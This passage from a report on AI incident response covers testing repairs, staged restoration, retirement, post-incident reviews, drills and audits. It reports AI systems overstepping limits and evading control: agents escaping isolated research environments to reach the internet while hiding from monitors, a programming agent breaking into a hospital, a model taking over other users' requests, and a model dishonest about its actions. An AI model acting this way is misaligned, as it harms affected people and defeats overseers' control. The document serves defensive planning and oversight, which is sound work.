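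Developers therefore also need adversarial testing, in which skilled people or AI agents who know how the fix works try to defeat it. They should record how many hours and attempts the first success took, since a fix defeated in 20 minutes is much weaker than one that lasted three weeks. This testing doesn't produce a 95% limit, because a better attacker might succeed where the testers failed.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, for example, reports an internal test of safeguards meant to stop people from extracting its models' hidden reasoning and training rival models on it. Automated attackers that adapted their methods to the defences succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

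The improvement is large, but OpenAI changed both the model and the safeguards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. An average can also hide a single attack that works reliably, so a developer deciding whether to restore a model should ask for the success rate of the best attack as well.

Staff also have to check that the repair has not caused new faults. They can rerun old jailbreaks, harmless requests and the most important customers' usual tasks on the repaired version.

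### Bringing users and features back in stages

Restoring a model in stages limits the damage if the fix fails. Take the programming agent that broke into a hospital, and suppose the developer cut network access for all agents outside its vetted group. It might restore access like this:

| Stage | Who gets access | What the agent can reach | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's security testers | A closed test network | The replayed attack fails and raises an alert |
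| 2 | 1% of customers, chosen from those with their own security staff | Approved addresses | No repeat, and staff have investigated every alert |
| 3 | 10% of customers | Approved addresses | No repeat in 300,000 tasks |
| 4 | Everyone | The wider internet | Extra monitoring continues for three months |

Staff should return to the previous stage after any confirmed repeat, without waiting to learn why it happened.

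The order in which users regain access depends on the danger. If the developer fears misuse, vetted customers can return early because they are less likely to use the model for attacks. If it fears malfunction, the first users should be people who can check the model's work and tolerate mistakes. In that case, even vetted hospitals should return late, provided their fallbacks are still working. Text-only features can usually return before those that let the model act, since a person can read an answer before using it.

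The figure of 300,000 tasks in stage 3 comes from the 3/*n* rule. Suppose the agent attempted a break-in once in every 100,000 tasks before the repair, and the service handles a million tasks a day. Staff need 300,000 tasks in a row without an attempt to show that the new rate is lower. That takes 30 days with 1% of the traffic, three days with 10%, or about seven hours with all of it.

If the repair did nothing, staff should expect about three break-ins during those 300,000 tasks, however quickly they restore traffic. Restoring it slowly reduces how many more occur before they can react. If confirming a break-in and stopping the agents takes a day, about ten more will happen at full traffic, but an average of only 0.1 at 1% of traffic. A developer with slow monitoring should therefore restore traffic slowly.

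Extra monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A service restored with similar monitoring may need more chips or lower usage limits.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest notifying customers in tiers, starting with those whose work affects safety. They also suggest remedies that vary by customer, such as future credits for individual subscribers and money for businesses that lost income. When the developer announces that the model is back, it should explain what has changed, because a repaired model may refuse requests or format answers in ways that break a customer's software.

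### Repair, permanent restriction or retirement

Repairing the model makes sense when staff understand the cause and can test a fix that doesn't remove most of what makes the model useful. A permanent restriction is better when the danger comes from an ability that only a few customers need. The developer could then limit that ability to vetted users.

Developers should consider retiring a model when a fault runs through the whole model. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a base model that seeks power whenever it has access to outside resources. In their scenario about the model that took over other users' requests, the company also cancels its plans to train that model further. A developer should check its other products for the same fault, since several may share one base model.

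OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it to the public. The Korea Times reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without the user's permission. Dropping it was easier than retiring a model in use, because no customer had built anything on it.

A temporary restriction can become permanent because nobody reviews it. The developer could set a 90-day deadline for restoring the feature, announcing a permanent restriction or retiring the model. If the developer misses the deadline, the feature should never be restored automatically.

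### How OpenAI and Anthropic resumed work in 2026

The pauses of 2026 mostly affected training, testing and internal use:

| Pause | What stopped | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, its largest planned run, and many other research jobs | OpenAI had restarted the largest run on 28 August |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October |
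| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity evaluations, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | The new delay below was in force |
| Anthropic, from 30 November | The first stage of training its next model | Still delayed, with a start planned for January |

The 28 August date comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and the account of Anthropic's summer pause comes from its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

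OpenAI had stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. In August, it began restarting them in stages. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then examined each job separately. It moved safety and alignment research to the new systems first. Many jobs involving Astra were still waiting on 18 August. OpenAI held back its largest run while it trained smaller models and looked for more evidence that they behaved as intended.

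In September OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had fixed the problem, without specifying what evidence that would require. Its tests went well beyond the network setting that had let the model out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of how teams of AI agents tried to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in the setup of OpenAI's services. These flaws and errors let the agents escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet.

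If OpenAI had repaired only the original error, it would have resumed training with those routes open. This is good evidence for testing a repaired system by attacking it before restoring it. OpenAI fixed the problems the agents found and put blocks in two independent layers of its network. It also said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Harder routes may remain, and a more capable model might find them.

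The evidence comes mainly from OpenAI, which announced the restart three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Neither group had verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more formal standard, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers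 can yet match the rigour of those industries. Even so, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for research jobs in which models act as agents.

A short safety case for restoring the programming agent might read:

> We claim that the agent will not enter systems without permission more than once in a million tasks. Our evidence is three million test tasks with no such entry and two weeks of attacks by outside testers. We assume that customers correctly list the systems they own. If an audit finds that more than 1% of those lists are wrong, this case no longer holds and we will reinstate the restriction.

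The stated assumption is especially useful, because it gives staff something to watch after the model returns.

A developer could put a repaired model through the checks that OpenAI's post of 18 November describes for new models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that before employees may use a model outside its isolated environment, OpenAI replays records of past programming work to see how the model behaves. Before public release, OpenAI repeats automated attacks and reviews the alerts from internal use. If the evidence is too weak, it may stop training or withhold the model.

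These episodes are weak evidence about how a developer would restore a model that customers rely on. OpenAI says the September pause really hurt it competitively, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, but the company could examine its own research jobs one at a time. A developer with thousands of businesses waiting could not do that for each customer, and would face far more pressure to hurry. Fable 5's return is a closer match, though the government largely controlled its timing.

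### The review after the incident

An after-action review establishes what happened and what the developer will change. O'Brien and colleagues want it to find the root cause and explain why the developer's earlier risk assessment missed the problem. They suggest including outside auditors or even competitors, who may understand the technology best.

Reviewers should begin with a timeline built from logs, because people remember events differently once they know the outcome. The timeline should show what staff knew at each point, including warnings they dismissed. Reviewers can then list every pre-release check and ask whether each one could have revealed the fault. If a check could have, they should find out whether it ran and who saw the result. When a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, testers had noticed something wrong, so a better test alone would not have solved the problem.

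Reviewers who stop at the first cause will usually produce one narrow repair. The incident of 20 September had at least three causes. The owners and dates in this table are invented.

| What went wrong | Change | Owner and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A network error let the model reach a public chatbot, and no other barrier stopped it | Block the route in two independent layers | Head of network security, 1 October |
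| The automatic stop failed | Build the stop into the systems that run the models | Head of research computing, 15 November |
| Staff were unsure whether to end the run | Make pausing the default and train on-call staff to do it | Head of incident response, 15 October |

OpenAI made the first two changes. The third cause deserves more attention because OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule for pausing suspect activity a month earlier. If the rule covered the September alert, reviewers should find out whether staff knew about it and had the means to follow it.

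Each change needs an owner and a date because a repair can stall halfway. For example, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's maintainers had corrected the source code in February 2026, before anyone knew the flaw was a security risk, but had not released a new version. Users therefore remained exposed for months. A review should count a change as finished only when someone has checked it on the live service.

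### What published reviews disclose and omit

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach is unusually detailed and describes warning signs from well before the break-in. OpenAI also explained publicly how agents that should have been isolated came to share a message board.

OpenAI's other disclosures leave out information that would help outsiders judge the repairs. CIOL notes that the company has not published independent tests of its new stop control, or said how often staff have used it or how many of those stops were false alarms.

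The four outside organisations now assessing OpenAI could fill some of these gaps, but their access is limited. ITPro reports that METR's assessment focuses on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

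Apollo Research, one of the four, published its terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

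These terms allow useful work on how models behave, but they are poorly suited to an after-action review, which has to establish what people knew and when. For example, a reviewer asking why news of the agents' message channel never reached OpenAI's incident leaders would need staff messages and interviews. O'Brien and colleagues point out that government bodies investigate serious accidents in aviation and chemical manufacturing. A similar body for AI would need the legal power to demand those records, so that its findings did not depend on the developer's consent.

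## Rehearsing the plan and judging whether it would work

Rehearsing a response plan can reveal many of the faults that a review after an incident would find only once they had done harm. Hurley notes in *How to get your tabletop exercise started* that US healthcare rules and the payment card industry's security standard already require regular tests of incident response plans.

### Three kinds of rehearsal

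In a **tabletop exercise**, a facilitator describes an incident to the people who would handle it and asks what each of them would do. It takes a few hours and doesn't touch live systems, so executives and lawyers can join in. A tabletop is good at exposing misunderstandings about who does what. For instance, the head of security may expect the lawyers to call the regulator, while the lawyers are waiting for security to ask them. It can't show that any equipment works, because participants only describe actions, such as switching to an older model, and don't carry them out.

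A **drill** tests one function by having staff carry it out. For example, someone phones the deputy shift lead at three in the morning and records how long the deputy takes to log in and restrict a test account. Drills reveal outdated phone numbers, expired passwords and staff who need 20 minutes to find the right control.

A **live test** moves real traffic to the fallback. Unlike the other two, it shows whether customers' software accepts the older model's answers. It can also cause an outage, so a developer might start with 1% of traffic for ten minutes at a quiet hour, leave out emergency services until they have tested their own fallbacks, and practise switching back.

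A small live test is a poor check of capacity. If the fallback has only enough chips for 60% of peak traffic, it will pass every test below that level but fail in a real withdrawal at peak traffic. Staff can test capacity separately by sending the fallback artificial requests at the peak rate.

All three need a stated aim. Brian Donohue, a researcher at Daylight Security, told Hurley that people who don't set one are "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons" with no measurable result. A useful aim for an AI developer would be for the shift lead to order the restriction within 20 minutes, without knowing the cause. The facilitator can then add obstacles, such as a monitor that stops reporting or a fallback that has the same fault.

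NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. They also suggest using AI agents to attack the controls, but only where an agent that exceeded its instructions could not harm critical systems.

### Evidence from other fields

Evidence that rehearsal improves real responses is mixed, and some of the best comes from medicine. Tim Draycott and colleagues (2006) compared births at a Bristol hospital before and after its staff began practising obstetric emergencies together. The number of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth fell from about 87 to 45 per 10,000, though other changes at the hospital could explain some of the fall. Erik Lenguerrand and colleagues (2020) later tested similar training in a randomised trial across 12 Scottish maternity units. They found no overall effect on a similar measure, and the training was harder to introduce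 widely than they had expected. Holding exercises is evidently not enough if staff run them badly or too few people attend.

In cybersecurity, IBM's 2023 survey of data breaches found that breaches cost $1.49 million less at organisations that did a lot of response planning and testing than at those that did little. Well-run companies probably test more and also suffer less damage for other reasons, so testing may explain only part of the difference.

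The case for live tests rests more on individual failures. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software code, deleted a live database by mistake. Staff discovered that none of the company's five backup and copying methods was working reliably. They recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer had happened to make six hours earlier. A practice restoration would have exposed the problem before an emergency. A live test might also have exposed the fault in the automatic stop that failed at OpenAI on 20 September 2026.

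A rehearsal can reveal faults in a plan, but people still have to fix them. In July 2004, US officials rehearsed their response to a simulated hurricane that flooded New Orleans. They were still turning the lessons into plans when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later.

### Exercises held for AI incidents

Hengesbaugh (2026) observes in *Thought for the week* that many organisations have tested their cybersecurity plans but few have updated them for AI incidents. He advises adding AI procedures to the existing plan, so that staff can rely on habits they already have.

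The US government began rehearsing with AI companies in June 2024. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a four-hour tabletop exercise that CISA held at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, for more than 50 experts from companies and governments. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) lists OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Scale AI, the FBI and the National Security Agency among the participants. At the time, CISA disclosed only that the scenario involved a cyberattack on an AI-enabled system.

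The main reported finding was that CISA learned whom to call at the companies, and the companies learned whom to call in government. Such contacts matter, since two years later OpenAI's warning to Australia went to a public mailbox.

CISA held a second exercise in September 2024 at Scale AI's headquarters in San Francisco, simulating an incident in financial services. It used the exercise to test a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The agency published the finished *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. The playbook explains what information companies can voluntarily send to CISA after an incident and how the agency will use it, but not when or how fast a developer should restrict a model. CISA has also released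 exercise scenarios that others can reuse. Its summary of the series gives no response times.

Research groups have mostly rehearsed government decisions. In Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues' *Infinite Potential* (2025), players at the research organisation RAND acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Over four runs, they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the agents themselves. They wanted a detailed response plan in place before any such crisis. In a related simulation by the Institute for Security and Technology, *Responding to the Unknown*, players representing US agencies received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier developer.

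*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercises closest to a deployment correction, which took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had state backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model with public weights and few safeguards, and the ministers lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

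Without agreed thresholds, the players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis. They also had no independent way to judge the model, so they relied on what its developer told them. A developer that wants an official to act on its warning should therefore prepare evidence that the official's own experts can check. The players found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings.

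Much less is public about the developers' own rehearsals. OpenAI says its teams work through "a range of potential scenarios" in preparedness exercises. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Anthropic declined to comment and describes executives planning mainly for the political aftermath of a disaster, including how to educate members of Congress. No frontier developer appears to have published the results of an exercise in which it practised withdrawing a model from customers.

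The best public evidence of how long a full withdrawal takes therefore comes from the real removal of Claude Fable 5, which happened within five hours of the government's letter. That figure doesn't include the time needed to detect a problem, because the alert came from the government.

### Timing a drill

Suppose a developer rehearses withdrawing a model that it also sells through partners' cloud platforms. Testers plant harmless requests that the classifier treats as dangerous. They measure the response time from the first answer the classifier should have blocked, because measuring from the first alarm would hide slow detection. The developer runs the drill twice, first with executives making the decision to withdraw the model and then with the shift lead making it.

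| Stage | First drill, minutes | After delegating the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 40 | 40 |
| Escalation to someone who may decide | 90 | 90 |
| Decision | 120 | 10 |
| Switch on the developer's own servers | 15 | 15 |
| Switch on partner clouds | 180 | 180 |
| **Total** | **445** | **335** |

In the first drill, escalation and decision together took 210 minutes, longer than the partner clouds took. Delegation cuts the decision from 120 minutes to 10, but escalation still takes 90 because the alarm passes through two other teams before it reaches the shift lead. The two stages now together take 100 minutes, so the partner clouds become the longest delay and account for more than half the total.

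The longest delay isn't always the best one to shorten next. Suppose partners carry 30% of the traffic and spend 120 of their 180 minutes finding someone with the authority to act. The developer could warn them as soon as it detects the problem, so that they look for that person while its own staff are deciding. Or it could send alarms straight to the shift lead and cut escalation to 20 minutes.

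| Plan | Own customers protected after | Partners' customers protected after | Average, weighted by traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drill | 265 minutes | 445 minutes | 319 minutes |
| Delegated decision | 155 | 335 | 209 |
| Delegated decision and early warning to partners | 155 | 220 | About 175 |
| Delegated decision and faster escalation | 85 | 265 | 139 |

Faster escalation is better if the model is malfunctioning, because it protects the average customer sooner. But early warning may be better if someone is misusing the model, because an attacker who loses access through the developer can move to a partner, and the danger lasts until the slowest partner has switched.

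A single drill can also mislead. If the deputy is unreachable on one night in five, one night-time drill has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Five drills on separate nights have a 67% chance of finding it, and 14 drills are needed for a 95% chance. The developer should run some drills on weekends and holidays, and record the slowest result as well as the typical one.

Frequent drills may teach staff to assume that every alarm is a test. One remedy is to have staff respond fully to every alarm until the person running the drill gives a code word. That person can also use the code word to stop the drill if a real incident begins.

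### A checklist for an outside judge

People outside the company can learn little about whether a plan would work from reading it, because a plan that would fail can still be well written. The useful evidence is what the company could have produced only by carrying out the plan.

| What to establish | What would prove it | Sign that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers work | Alert records from planted test requests, next to the written thresholds | Thresholds such as "significant risk", with no value or example |
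| Someone can act at any hour | Call and login times from an unannounced night drill | Every drill took place on a weekday afternoon |
| That person has real authority | The signed decision-rights table, and a log of a restriction ordered without executives | Executives approved every past restriction |
| Staff can restrict one feature or group of users | A system log showing the change and its reversal on live traffic | The only control that staff have used is full shutdown |
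| The fallback can take over | Load-test results at peak traffic, and error rates from major customers' software | A few employees tried the older model |
| Partners will carry out an order | Times from each partner's latest test order | A contract clause that nobody has tested |
| Essential customers can cope | A dated allowlist, with results of customers' own switch-off tests | The list matches the largest accounts |
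| Warnings reach the right people | A test call that a named official or engineer confirmed | The contact is a general mailbox |
| A dangerous model stays off | A record of an independent reviewer refusing or delaying a return | The product's owner signs the approval |
| The company learns from exercises | A fault from one exercise report, the change, and a later test of that change | The same fault appears in two reports running |

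Several of these records will be missing for innocent reasons. For instance, a young company may never have had to restore a dangerous model, so its reviewer will have had nothing to refuse. The judge could ask for a simulated case instead.

A record of failures in exercises is often a good sign. A developer that found its partners took 180 minutes to respond, and then cut that to 60, has a better plan than one that never measured the time. If ten exercises reveal no faults, they were probably too easy.

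Companies can prepare for an inspection, so an assessor should test something the company didn't choose. The simplest way is to pick a name from that night's rota, call that person at an hour the assessor chooses, and ask them to restrict a test account.

### Who will check these plans

Illinois will require the first regular audits. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party each year to check their compliance with the state's safety law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Crowell & Moring add that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report.

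These audits should cover part of a response plan, because developers' safety frameworks must address incident response. But an auditor will check only whether a developer complies with its own framework. If the developer has committed only to a prompt response, the auditor has no deadline to check. Plans for incidents below the law's high threshold could also fall outside the audit.

California and New York have no equivalent requirement, and other states may face resistance if they propose one. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), New York Assemblymember Alex Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in states including Massachusetts.

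The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is broader but voluntary. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method. An auditor could reasonably count a shutdown switch as a control and test it. The accord's four commitments also call for companies to fix problems, but they don't mention withdrawing a model, so an auditor could leave withdrawal out of the assessment without the company breaking its commitments.

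Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. So far, Anthropic has gone further. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. METR may publish findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the findings.

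That remit is wide enough for METR to examine how Anthropic responds to incidents, though Anthropic has not said that it will test a withdrawal. METR cannot see customer data, which would make it hard to check how staff handle misuse by a real customer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. A timed drill would suit such a small team because it takes a few hours and doesn't require reading every document.

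Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower roles or closer ties to the company. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, will evaluate models and test them adversarially. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter. If the ties amount to a financial interest, the Illinois rule would bar Accenture from auditing Anthropic there.

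OpenAI's arrangement is less likely to cover its response plan. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the company says its initial assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Apollo Research, for example, will examine whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against the company and whether its monitors would detect this. The findings would help in judging detection, but they would not show how long OpenAI needs to restrict a model that customers are using.

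None of these arrangements clearly requires anyone to measure how long a withdrawal takes. A developer could add a clause to an evaluator's contract letting the evaluator choose the hour of an unannounced drill each quarter and publish how long each stage took.
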